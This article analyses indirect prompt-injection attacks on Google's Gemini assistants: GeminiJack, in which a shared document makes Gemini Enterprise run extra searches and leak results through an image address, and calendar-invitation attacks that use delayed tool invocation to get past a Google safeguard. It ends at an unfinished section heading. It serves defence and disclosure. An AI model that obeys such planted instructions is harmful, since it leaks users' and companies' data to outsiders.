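# Zero-click data theft through shared files in Google Workspace and Gemini Enterprise

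## What the attack is and which Google assistants it concerns

Google Workspace is Google's suite of office applications, including Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar. Gemini is the name of Google's family of language models and of several assistants that run on them. Some of these assistants read an employee's mail, files and appointments to answer questions about them. Part of that material comes from outside the organisation, since anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email or an invitation, and often share a document. An outsider can write instructions for the assistant into such an item. If the assistant reads these instructions while answering an employee's question and follows them, it may gather other data that the employee is allowed to see and pass it to the outsider, even if the employee never opened the item.

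Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection. One example in Google's products is GeminiJack, a flaw that Noma Security discovered in June 2025 and that Google has since patched. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, it affected Gemini Enterprise (Google's set of corporate assistant tools) and Vertex AI Search (a platform for building search applications).

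### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. When it works as an office assistant, the software around it combines the developer's system instructions (answer from company sources, be polite), the employee's question, and any emails or files the software has fetched into one long input, called the context. The software usually marks where each part begins and ends, and developers train models to give the marked parts different weight. But this is learned behavior, and nothing enforces it the way an operating system stops an ordinary user from deleting system files. If a memo ends with a request for summaries in French, the model may well summarize it in French, even though the employee wanted English.

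*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to the lack of separation between instructions and data in language models. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname. The two attacks have similar causes, but the defence against SQL injection doesn't work for language models. A programmer can send the command and the surname to a database separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Prompt injection is also not deterministic, unlike SQL injection. The same text may work once and fail the next time, so one failed attempt is little evidence that a system is safe.

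In the direct form of the attack, the attacker types to the model. In the indirect form, which Brodt and colleagues date to 2023, the attacker targets the user by preparing a web page, document or email and leaving it where the application will retrieve it. One prepared item can work against every user whose application retrieves it. Google's help page about Workspace describes the same route, in which an attacker shares malicious content with a user, "who then unintentionally references this malicious content in prompts".

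An attacker who gets text into a model's context may still fail, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Brodt and colleagues treat overcoming such refusals (jailbreaking) as a separate stage of an attack. They add that no jailbreak is necessary if the planted instruction asks for something the model would do anyway, and for office assistants this exception matters more than the rule. These assistants routinely search a mailbox for a word and put the results into an answer. Each step of a theft can look just as routine, and the steps are a theft only because of who asked for them and where the answer goes.

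### How a search puts the outsider's text before the model

A company's files do not all fit into a language model's context, so the relevant ones have to be selected for each request. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Google Cloud's *Agent Search on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes as a language model combined with a data retrieval system, "or in other words, a search engine". For example, a buyer at a furniture company might ask her assistant which delivery dates the suppliers have confirmed for spring.

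1. Before she asks anything, the system has split the company's documents into passages and built an index of them, in which passages with similar meaning lie close together.
2. When her question arrives, the software searches the index for passages that match it and that she has permission to read.
3. The software copies the best matches into the context, next to her question.
4. The model writes an answer from them, often with links to the documents it used.

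(Some connectors skip the index and query the source at the moment of the question. For the attack this makes little difference.)

If one of the matching documents comes from a stranger, it may have a title about spring deliveries and an instruction planted in the middle. The search retrieves it because it resembles the question, without assessing whether its author can be trusted, and places the stranger's passage in the context beside the real contracts. TechRepublic's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* gives roughly this account of Noma's finding, reporting that Gemini Enterprise gathered relevant items whenever an employee ran a search and treated everything inside them as safe to interpret.

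The permission check in step 2 protects against colleagues reading files they aren't authorized to see, but it helps much less against this attack. The buyer is allowed to read the stranger's document because he shared it with her, and she is also allowed to read the data he wants to steal.

### The four conditions

A theft of this kind needs four things to happen in order:

1. The item arrives somewhere the assistant can look, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a shared drive.
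2. The assistant retrieves it in answer to some question.
3. The model obeys the planted instruction.
4. The data has a way out to the attacker.

The theft fails if any one of these steps fails. If an administrator blocks documents from outside, the item never arrives and the assistant can't retrieve it. If the item arrives but matches no question, it stays out of the context, whatever its wording. If the model retrieves the item but treats it only as content, the buyer gets a normal summary, perhaps with an odd sentence in it. If the model follows the instructions in it and writes the confidential figures into an answer that appears only on the buyer's own screen, the answer is spoiled but the attacker still doesn't receive the figures.

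Injecting instructions and stealing data are separate steps, though people often speak of them as one. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes an attack on Gemini after it had stopped displaying images and processing links from outside addresses the way it once had. Those two features had made it easy to get data out, so the researchers still had to find another way to do so after the injection succeeded.

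The same point in symbols, for anyone who has to compare defences:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{arrives}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{arrives}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{way out} \mid \text{obeyed})$$

Theft is impossible if any of the four factors is zero, but a small factor still leaves some risk. An administrator can close a sharing route completely, and a developer can stop a page from loading images from unknown servers. Training and filters make the assistant less likely to obey planted instructions, but they don't reduce that chance to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the overall chance of theft is 2% each time someone asks a question that might bring up the planted item. Over a hundred such questions, if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A planted document can stay in a drive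 for months while people ask those questions.

These conditions concern theft. An assistant that follows a stranger's instructions can do other harm even if the data has no way out, for instance by giving the buyer a false delivery date. A defender also has to close every way out, because the attacker needs only one.

Brodt and colleagues use a longer scheme of seven stages, from initial access through persistence and lateral movement to the attacker's final objective. They built it for attacks that behave like malware by persisting in an assistant's memory or spreading between users. They note that attackers may skip or merge stages, and a theft completed within a single question can skip most of the middle stages.

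### What the victim still does in a zero-click attack

An attack is zero-click when the victim need not open, accept or click the attacker's item, though the victim may still have to use the assistant in the ordinary way. Press accounts of GeminiJack blur this. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says the method "did not require any user interaction". SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* gives Noma's reason for the label, which is that the attack starts by itself when the target completes a routine search. This fuller description is more accurate, because the furniture buyer did interact with her own assistant about her own work. If she had asked it nothing, the document in the drive would have had no effect.

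This means the defence cannot rely on the user spotting the attack. In phishing, the fraud that most staff training is about, the victim sees a suspicious message and has a chance to question it. On the help page mentioned above, Google advises users to avoid links from untrustworthy sources and to take care with shared files from unknown senders. That advice is sensible, but users cannot take care with a file they have never noticed. The question they ask the assistant doesn't alert them either, because it is the kind of question the company bought the assistant to answer.

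### Four products called Gemini, or nearly

Whether an organisation is exposed depends on which assistant it runs, and Google has made that hard to keep straight.

The Gemini app is the chatbot at gemini.google.com. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* says that "Gemini Apps", "Gemini app" and "Gemini" can all refer to it. People know it as a consumer product, but employees also use it with work accounts. An older beta page, Google's *Turn Workspace apps in Gemini on or off (Beta)*, describes it as a core service in most Workspace editions, and adult users can let it use their content in Calendar, Docs, Drive and Gmail. A newer settings page lets administrators turn that access on or off.

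Gemini in Workspace is the assistant inside Google's office applications. In its instructions for administrators, Google lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Meet and Chat among the services that have it, with the features on by default. In certain editions, an administrator can turn them off for individual services, but a user in Gmail can still ask Gemini about a Drive file when Gemini is off for Drive. The Gemini app has a separate switch. According to an older copy of Google's instructions, turning the app off does not affect the AI features in Workspace services.

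Gemini Enterprise comes from Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses. It reaches company data through connectors, which are configured links to each source. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise frequently asked questions* lists connectors for Drive, Calendar and Gmail, along with Microsoft's SharePoint and Outlook, ServiceNow, Jira and Confluence. A planted email can therefore end up in the same context as records from a different system. A business with Workspace does not necessarily have Gemini Enterprise, but many have both, according to Google Cloud's *Do your best work, faster*. A business may also have Gemini Enterprise without its IT department having set it up, since anyone with an email address can start the small-business edition. People who signed up on their own keep their personal instance after their company buys centrally, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise*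 help page for Workspace customers.

Developers use Vertex AI Search, which Google now calls Agent Search, to add a search engine with generated answers to a website or intranet, or to handle retrieval in a RAG system. An employee may use it daily through an intranet search box without ever seeing its name.

These names have changed a lot. The dates below come from Google's announcements and release notes. Google (2024) gives the date in the first row, and a Google Cloud release note gives the date in the last. The Agentspace dates come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes*, and those for the search product come from its *Agent Search release notes*. The dates for changes to the wider platform come from *The new Gemini Enterprise* (Delahunty and Gerstenhaber, 2026) and *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents* (Gerstenhaber and Bachman,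 2026).

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | Duet AI for Google Workspace Enterprise (an add-on) | Gemini Enterprise (the same add-on) |
| 2 April 2025 | Vertex AI Agent Builder | AI Applications |
| 2 October 2025 | AI Applications | Vertex AI Search |
| 9 October 2025 | Google Agentspace | Gemini Enterprise |
| 22 April 2026 | Vertex AI Search | Agent Search |
| 22 April 2026 | Vertex AI (the developer platform) | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
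| 22 April 2026 | Gemini Enterprise (one product) | Gemini Enterprise (a portfolio, which includes the Gemini Enterprise app for employees) |
| 16 July 2026 | NotebookLM Enterprise | Gemini Notebook Enterprise |

"Gemini Enterprise" has had three meanings in a little over two years. In a 2024 article, it means a Workspace add-on, which Google stopped selling when it moved the AI features into the Business and Enterprise editions of Workspace. Since October 2025 it has meant the former Agentspace, and since April 2026 it has also covered a developer platform. Noma found the GeminiJack flaw in June 2025, when the product was still called Agentspace.

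The release notes are an unreliable guide to what the product was called at a given time, because Google appears to have relabelled old entries. An entry dated 31 July 2025 announces the general availability of "Gemini Enterprise", ten weeks before the product had that name, while neighbouring entries still refer to Agentspace. The search product's names are also confusing, though less so. Its search component was already called Vertex AI Search when the umbrella product had a different name, and the Google Cloud console kept the old names after the latest renaming. Google Cloud states at each renaming that the functionality stayed the same, so a new name is not evidence that the flaw was fixed.

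The product names matter because Google documents its protections separately for each product. Its help page for Workspace closely resembles its page for the Gemini app, *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. On the Workspace page, Google writes that Gemini "may filter or block some responses"; on the app page, it writes that Gemini "may block some inputs". The same mechanism may be behind both statements, but the wording does not establish this. Neither page mentions Model Armor, the tool for screening prompts and responses that Google Cloud offers with Gemini Enterprise. On its page about Gemini Enterprise editions, Google Cloud compares that product's security controls with those of consumer Gemini in a table that has no column for Gemini in Workspace.

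Google Cloud says in its FAQ that all editions of Gemini Enterprise include Model Armor. However, the release note that introduced Model Armor on 15 September 2025, when the product was still called Agentspace, refers administrators to instructions for enabling it. A company whose subscription includes Model Armor may therefore still need to check that someone has turned it on.

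## How the GeminiJack flaw let one shared document leak company data

GeminiJack met all four conditions for a theft, in a product that Google was selling to large companies. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Noma Security, the company that found the flaw, and especially from Sasi Levi, who leads its security research. Google has said very little, but it confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the vulnerability. The account of how the attack worked is therefore well supported, but there is much less support for claims about how much an attacker could have taken and from how many people.

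### The planted item

The attacker first wrote an ordinary-looking Google Doc, calendar event or email and shared it with someone at the company. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) quotes Noma as saying that the item contained instructions for the assistant to search for sensitive terms such as "budget", "finance" or "acquisition" and put the results in the address of an image on a server the attacker controlled. In an email, these instructions could be in the subject line.

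The text of such an item has to resemble a question that employees ask, or the search will never retrieve it, and it has to include instructions for what to steal. In the example from Noma that SecurityWeek quotes, the document is about budgets, so the search retrieves it when somebody asks to see the budgets. The instructions inside could then have Gemini collect every document containing "confidential", "legal", "salary" or "API key" (a string that works like a password between programs). The attacker can write this without knowing anything about the company's files, and a company that marks its sensitive documents "confidential" makes them easier to find.

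Up to this point every system worked as designed. Google Docs lets outsiders share files, in Noma's example without notifying anyone, and Gmail accepts mail from strangers. Gemini Enterprise read these sources because the company had connected them. Noma's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, point out that a company chooses the sources in advance and that the system then has persistent access to them for every user's queries. The company could have stopped the shared-document version of the attack here by refusing files from outside. Google could have stopped the attack by leaving outsiders' items out of the index, or weakened it by labelling them so that later stages treated them differently.

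### The employee's search

An employee then searched Gemini Enterprise for something routine, such as "Q4 Budget plans". The search engine found the planted document among the company's own budget files and copied it into the context. The search was again working normally, since the document was about budgets.

Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) and Noma both say, in the same words, that any employee's search could set off the attack. But if the index respects sharing permissions, this is true only of employees who could open the planted document themselves. That may be one person, if the attacker shared it with a single address, or a whole department, if the attacker used a mailing group. The press accounts don't mention how Noma shared its document, so it is unclear from them how many people's searches one document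 could have affected.

Some accounts of GeminiJack leave out the employee's search. Brodt and colleagues write that "merely sharing" a document or invitation triggered the theft. Their table of attacks is more accurate, because it classes GeminiJack as retrieval-dependent, which means that the planted instruction acts only when a search brings it into the context. They class some other attacks, such as one on ChatGPT called Zombie Agent, as retrieval-independent. Removing the planted item from the source and the index should stop a retrieval-dependent attack, but an attack stored in an assistant's memory may continue after the original item is gone.

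### The second search

Gemini read the instructions in the planted document and acted on them as if the employee had typed them. According to SC Media, the assistant answered the employee's question about the budget, but also searched Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other connected parts of Workspace for what the attacker had specified, such as emails from the sales department.

This second search ran with the employee's permissions, as Expert Insights notes, so the permission check had no reason to refuse it.

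Two kinds of safeguard could have worked at this step. The model could have treated the document as material to summarize, which developers train models to do, with imperfect results. Alternatively, the software around the model could have restricted what the model did after reading an outsider's text. Answering a question about fourth-quarter budget plans doesn't require a search for API keys, so software that fixed the list of searches before opening any document would have blocked the extra one. But this restriction would also block many legitimate follow-up searches whose terms come from the first result. For example, an employee might want the contract with a supplier and then every email that mentions the contract's number. An assistant that can't do this is less useful, so a developer would have an understandable reason to allow such searches.

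### The image address that carried the results

At this point Gemini had collected the data, but the attacker still had none of it. The way out was an image.

A web page usually contains an address for each picture, and the browser fetches the picture from that address when it displays the page. The address can end with extra text, which the receiving server gets along with the request. The planted instructions told Gemini to finish its answer with an image whose address began with the attacker's domain and ended with the results of the second search. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent those results to the attacker's server as part of the address. The server didn't have to send a picture back. Marketing emails use the same method when they include an invisible image that tells the sender someone has opened the message.

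In *New AI-Native Threat*, published by the technology news site TechNadu, Levi says that Google "didn't filter HTML output" (HTML is the language used to write web pages). The image tag that Gemini had produced therefore reached the browser intact.

Of all the failures in the chain, this was probably the easiest to prevent, because the fix requires no judgment from a language model. Ordinary software can delete every image tag that points to an unknown server, and the page can restrict the browser to loading images from a list of approved servers. Google knew about this route, since in June 2025 it was already describing the blocking of outside images as one of Gemini's defences. Tenable ran into such a restriction when it attacked other Gemini products. The protection evidently didn't cover the product that Noma tested, so finding a control in one Gemini product is weak evidence that another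 has it.

The browser behaved correctly, since it cannot tell whether an image address leads to a chart or contains a stolen email. The company's other security tools also had little to detect. In TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution*, James Maude of the security company BeyondTrust explains that traditional controls scan for executable code or scripts containing malware, and the malicious commands are neither. The browser also sent only one ordinary request. If the connection was encrypted, equipment on the company's network could see the name of the attacker's server but not the text after it, unless the company decrypts its employees' web traffic. A rule that lets browsers contact only approved servers, which TechNadu recommends, would have blocked the request, but it is hard to apply in an office where people need the open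 web.

Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025) reports that the planted instructions could make an AI agent send files to an external email address or website. The website part loosely matches the image request, but the more detailed accounts do not describe any outgoing email, and the image address carried text rather than files. A check for past exposure to GeminiJack should start with image requests.

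### What Noma demonstrated

Noma published a step-by-step proof of concept, with a video that shows information leaving a Gemini Enterprise environment after a search. Levi told TechNadu that his team had extracted lengthy emails this way but hadn't verified the maximum amount of data one request could carry.

That admission is hard to square with the larger claims. According to Paganini, a single injection could take years of emails, a full calendar and entire document repositories, and Levi himself told Security Boulevard that whole repositories could "be easily exfiltrated". The second search could cover all of this material, but it returns only a selection of passages, and the model has to write the stolen text into an answer of limited length. Suppose, for illustration, that a mailbox holds 20,000 emails of 1,500 characters each, or 30 million characters in total, and that one answer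 can carry 10,000 characters. Emptying the mailbox would take 3,000 searches by the employee, each of which would have to retrieve the planted item and return different emails.

An attacker could extract a little more by editing the instructions in the shared document, which he owns, from time to time to request new data. The press accounts don't report that Noma tried this. The amount of data stolen is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker who knows what he wants may need only one email. An email containing a password or the price of an acquisition would fit easily within the amount Noma extracted.

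Noma's published results, as the press reports them, also lack a success rate. One successful run proves that the whole chain can work, but it doesn't show how often it would work in a real company. A researcher who writes both the planted document and the employee's question can make sure they match. In a company with thousands of budget files, the planted document has to compete with all of them for a place in the context, and even if it gets there, the model may sometimes ignore its instructions. Google's confirmation makes it very unlikely that the demonstration was a fluke or a trick of editing, but it doesn't include a success rate either.

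### Claims of millions affected

TechRepublic reported that the flaw had affected millions of users, but that figure does not appear in Google's statement to SecurityWeek or in the passages of Noma's report that other outlets quote. Without a primary source, the figure should not be used to assess the flaw's impact.

The number may come from confusing Gemini Enterprise with Google Workspace, which has a huge user base. The flaw was in Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, and a company was exposed only if it used one of these and had connected sources that outsiders could write to. The published accounts don't include a test of Gemini in Workspace, the assistant inside Gmail and Docs, so a company that had only that assistant cannot tell from GeminiJack whether it was exposed.

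A second exaggeration is the claim that someone actually stole data. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies GeminiJack as an "AI incident" that had directly led to harm. The entry is labelled as machine-written, and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry is also inconsistent. It includes a separate machine-written classification for each of eleven news articles about the flaw. Nine classify it as an incident, while the two for the SC Media and Security Boulevard articles classify it as a hazard because those articles report no actual harm. "Hazard" is the better reading. The other nine classifications seem to treat "allowed attackers to steal" as meaning that attackers did steal.

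There is no public evidence that criminals or spies used GeminiJack, but that is only some comfort because the attack was hard to notice. The employee got the answer she had asked for, and the only trace on her side was one image request among the thousands a browser makes in a day. Google would be best placed to look for old answers containing images from unfamiliar servers, but it has not said publicly whether it did. A company that keeps detailed browser or proxy logs from 2025 could search them for unusually long image addresses requested from its Gemini Enterprise pages. Finding none would be useful evidence only if the logs recorded full addresses.

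### From the report to the fix

The accounts agree on the order of events and disagree about when they began.

| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025, or 6 May | Noma finds the flaw during a security assessment and reports it to Google the same day | Paganini |
| August 2025 | Google confirms receipt of the report and starts to work with Noma on a fix | Infosecurity Magazine |
| By November 2025 | Google and Noma resolve the issue | SC Media |
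| 8 December 2025 | Noma publishes its report | Infosecurity Magazine |

Sources probably disagree about the first date because of its format. Paganini gives it as "05/06/25", which most Europeans would read as 5 June and most Americans as 6 May. Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media say June, SecurityWeek says May, and TechNadu says 6 May. June fits slightly better because it leaves a shorter gap before the confirmation in August, but this is a guess.

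The August date is odder, because companies normally acknowledge a security report within days. Infosecurity Magazine may mean the date Google confirmed the flaw. Only one account gives this date, so it is weak evidence that Google responded slowly. Still, Paganini's remark that Google "quickly addressed the issue" is generous, since the repair took about five months.

SecurityWeek reported in December that Google had fully mitigated the flaw in "recent weeks". If that is right, the flaw was probably still open on 9 October, when Google relaunched Agentspace as Gemini Enterprise. New customers that autumn could not have known about it, because Noma followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure and published only after the fix. TechRepublic was wrong to describe Google as "scrambling to contain" the flaw on 11 December, because the fix had come several weeks earlier.

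### What Google changed

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google fixed the flaw by changing how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with the systems that index and retrieve documents for them. It also fully separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise, so the two no longer use the same model-driven workflows or retrieval-augmented generation.

Noma makes a stronger claim in its report, that the fix "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion in the RAG processing pipeline". But Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know what had changed. The possibilities he listed included sanitizing the content, changing the parsing rules and restructuring the retrieval pipeline. It is hard to see how Noma could know that the fix reached the core issue without knowing what Google changed. The safest reading is that Google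 blocked the attack Noma had reported.

The missing details matter because different repairs leave different risks behind:

- If Google removes suspicious text from documents before the model reads them, an attacker may get through by wording the instruction differently.
- If it stops the answer from loading outside images, the model may still obey strangers, and the attacker needs another way out.
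- If it prevents retrieved text from starting new searches, a planted instruction may still misuse whatever the employee's own search has brought up.

Google may have done all of these things or only one. The reported change to retrieval and indexing suggests Google altered something before the answer stage, but doesn't show whether it also fixed the unfiltered HTML that Levi described.

Separating the two products limits the damage from future flaws, because a flaw in machinery they share exposes the customers of both. It doesn't make either product better at resisting planted instructions, and test results for one no longer apply to the other. A company that runs Gemini Enterprise for its staff and Agent Search (the current name of Vertex AI Search) behind its intranet therefore has to test each one separately.

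Customers cannot check a version number to see whether the flaw is fixed, because Google runs these products on its own servers and updates them for everyone at once. Google documents some fixes in more detail. For example, a February 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, on an unrelated flaw in the developer tool Vertex AI Experiments, includes the affected versions, a public vulnerability number and a note that customers don't need to do anything. SecurityWeek, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine cite neither a vulnerability number nor a bulletin for GeminiJack. No one outside Google appears to have published a retest of the repaired product, so the claim that the fix works relies on Google's word and on Noma's work with Google.

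That is decent evidence about the original attack. Google had five months and a working example, and Noma would have had good reason to say so if its demonstration had still worked in December. It is much weaker evidence about variations on the attack, particularly since other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. SC Media compares GeminiJack with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and TechNadu compares it with ForcedLeak, which exposed customer records in Salesforce's Agentforce. These products have different code, which suggests that the weakness lies in their general design and that fixing one method of attack leaves others available.

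Blocking the image would have kept the stolen text from reaching the attacker without anyone analysing a prompt. This contradicts Levi's claim to Security Boulevard that only an additional layer of security that analyses prompts can stop such attacks. Noma, which found the attack, sells security for AI systems, as TechFinitive points out. Elad Luz of Oasis Security, whom TechFinitive also quotes, advises reviewing which data sources the assistant can reach, including those outside Google, and giving it access only where there is a clear business reason. That advice holds up whatever Google changed, because a planted instruction to search for salaries can't find a payroll archive that nobody has connected.

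## How calendar invitations were used to steer Gemini

Blocking unknown images would have stopped GeminiJack, but an assistant that can open web pages or edit a calendar can leak data in other ways. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack that used a calendar invitation to make Gemini open a web address ending in stolen text on the victim's phone. In January 2026 the application security company Miggo published an attack that used an invitation to make Gemini write stolen text into a new calendar event, where the attacker could read it.

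### The assistants and how they divide their work

Nassi and colleagues attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They used only their own accounts, and the assistants ran on models from early 2025, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair write that an invitation can exploit "Gemini for Workspace's agentic architecture", which sounds like the assistant inside Gmail and Docs, but they listed neither that assistant nor Gemini Enterprise among their targets. They also assumed the victim would be a private individual. Still, an employee who lets the Gemini app read a work account gives it the same kind of access to company mail and appointments.

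In each of these assistants, one language model, called the orchestrator, responds to the user and plans the work. It assigns tasks to agents, smaller components with their own tools. The Calendar agent can list, create and delete events. The Gmail agent reads mail, and a Utilities agent can open applications and web addresses on an Android phone.

As a precaution, Google designed the system so that only the orchestrator can start an agent. Each agent's context stays private, and the orchestrator receives only its output. A Calendar agent that reads a malicious invitation therefore can't start the Utilities agent itself. But its output can still carry an attacker's instruction, because it has to include the information the user asked for. If the user asks for this week's events, the output is a list of titles, and an instruction in one of those titles reaches the orchestrator.

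### A title that waits for a thank-you

The attacker needs only the victim's email address. He sends a calendar invitation with instructions in the title, or an email with instructions in the subject line. A setting determines whether the invitation appears in the calendar without the victim's consent. The planted text enters the assistant's context only when the victim asks about upcoming events or recent mail.

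The researchers say that a shared document's name can also contain the instructions. But their worked examples use invitations and emails, so the study is weaker evidence about shared files than GeminiJack is.

The team then ran into a Google defence that kept a planted instruction from immediately starting an unrelated agent. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), a later article from the security company where Yair works, explains that they got around it with delayed tool invocation, a technique the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier. The planted text tells the assistant to wait and act after the user's next ordinary remark, such as a word of thanks. When the user thanks the assistant for reading out the week's meetings, the orchestrator starts the agent the attacker wanted. The defence presumably failed because the action followed a message from the user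 rather than coming straight after the outsider's text.

Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because it needs some interaction, but only of a kind that most users perform several times a day. It still counts as zero-click, but the delayed version needs the victim to ask a question and then reply to the answer. Someone who reads the list of meetings and closes the app is safe for the moment. The researchers expect future attacks to need even less interaction, because some systems already run a language model on incoming messages without waiting for a question. Their example is Apple Intelligence, which summarizes notifications as they arrive.

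### Five classes of attack

The study sorts the attacks by how far the planted text reaches beyond the answer it first appears in.

| Class | What the planted text achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | It changes the assistant's answers for the rest of one conversation | The assistant recommends an investment that the attacker chose |
| Long-term memory poisoning | It puts a false entry into the assistant's saved information, which later conversations use | Lasting disinformation |
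| Tool misuse | It makes the agent that read the invitation misuse its own tools | The Calendar agent deletes a meeting |
| Automatic agent invocation | It makes the orchestrator start a different agent | The Google Home agent opens a window |
| Automatic app invocation | It makes the assistant start another application on an Android phone | The browser sends meeting titles to the attacker |

The press focused on the smart-home results, in which the researchers used a calendar invitation to open an apartment's windows, switch on its boiler and turn on its lights. Offices have little reason to worry about attacks on home devices, but these results show how far the assistant's permissions extended. Text planted in an invitation could make the assistant use anything else the user had connected to it, including tools unrelated to appointments.

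The researchers say they demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, but their descriptions support about eleven. For the long-term memory scenario, they rely on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger. They say only that an attacker could use their spam technique for phishing, and could build a worm that steals a victim's contacts and emails itself to them.

### What the researchers got out of mail and calendars

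Two of the scenarios steal the kind of data that matters most to a company. To steal the meeting names, the team sent two invitations. The first made Gemini add a web address to its answer, ending in the names of the day's events. The second made it open that address once the user said thanks. The phone's browser then requested the page, and the server logged the full address, including the event names.

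As in GeminiJack, the data left as part of a web address. Here the assistant opened the browser itself instead of relying on an image to load, so a filter that removes images from its answers would not have stopped the theft.

The request contained the titles of six meetings, which the researchers had evidently made up for the test. In the email version, a single planted email was enough, and the request contained the subject line of one other message. The study calls this the exfiltration of emails, though no text from the body of an email left the account. Subject lines can still be sensitive, because some services put login codes in them and the subject of a message from a law firm may reveal that a deal exists.

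Both thefts relied on Android, because the assistant can start other applications only where the operating system allows it. A company whose employees used Gemini in a web browser or on iPhones was not exposed to these thefts, although the other classes of attack could still affect it. As with GeminiJack, there is no success rate, because the team recorded videos of successful attacks but doesn't say how many attempts each one took.

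### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues wanted to correct a belief they found common in the industry, that attacks on AI systems need experts, costly hardware and inside knowledge. They adapted a risk-assessment method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. In this method, analysts rate each threat's impact and likelihood, then look up the resulting risk in a table.

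The impact is the worst of four grades, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For most of the attacks the definitions give these scores:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise: 2, because the attacker needs roughly the skills of a computing graduate
- window of opportunity: 3, because the attack can start at any time
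- knowledge: 2, because the attacker must know the victim's email address
- preparation time: 3, because it takes less than a day
- user interaction: 2, because the victim only has to ask a common question

$$L = \frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

An average score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for interaction because the victim has to type in personal details, and its average of about 2.2 makes it "likely". Email theft has a critical privacy impact on this scale and theft of meeting details has a severe one, so the risk is critical for emails and very high for meetings.

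Of the 14 threats, the researchers rate four as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. They conclude that 73% pose a high to critical risk, and many summaries repeat that figure. But ten of the 14 threats on their list are in that range, which is 71%. Eleven out of 15 would give 73%, so perhaps an earlier draft had one more threat. The difference is trivial, but the list is safer to cite.

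A more serious limitation is that "likely" doesn't account for how often the model follows the planted text. All six scores describe how easy the attack is to attempt or how much the victim has to do. An attack that works once in fifty attempts gets the same 2.5 as one that works every time, so the rating is not a probability of theft. The impact grades are also coarse, because stealing one subject line and stealing a mailbox full of passwords both count as critical.

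The researchers then estimated how much risk would remain if a developer combined five defences:

1. Agents don't share their contexts with one another.
2. The assistant can't start a chain of agents or tools from a single request.
3. Fixed rules check what goes into and comes out of each agent.
4. The user has to confirm operations that involve outside data.
5. The software works out the request twice, with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the two results differ.

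The fifth and least familiar idea is to compare what the assistant does with and without a document. In GeminiJack, the extra search for API keys would have appeared only in the run that included the planted document, which would have revealed the attack. But legitimate requests also produce differences. If an employee asks the assistant to book the time that a client proposes in an email, the assistant can do so only in the run that includes the email, so users would see many false warnings.

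The researchers assume that, with all five defences in place, an attacker would need deep knowledge of AI, a cluster of expensive processors, details of how the defences work and several months. The likelihood, which is the average of six scores, falls to 7/6, or about 1.17. That is just below the threshold of 1.2, so it counts as "unlikely", and no threat remains above medium. If one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and the theft of emails would be a high risk again. The researchers didn't build or attack these defences, so the reduction is an estimate.

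### Google's response to the study

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the team online on 6 March. The 90 days ended in May, but the researchers waited longer to publish. On 26 June, Google asked them to include its reply in the paper, which they published in August.

In that reply, Google lists three kinds of change. It broadened user confirmations, so the assistant must ask before "potentially risky operations involving Workspace data" and before it works across applications or controls devices. It also got better at telling safe links from unsafe ones, and it deployed classifier models that try to recognize planted instructions. Google says it tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations, but it gives no figures.

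Google also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on live products. In the longer version of the same statement, Google thanks the researchers for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". That description fits the evidence better, and the word "theoretical" is no reason to treat the findings as less severe.

### Miggo's attack through a new calendar event

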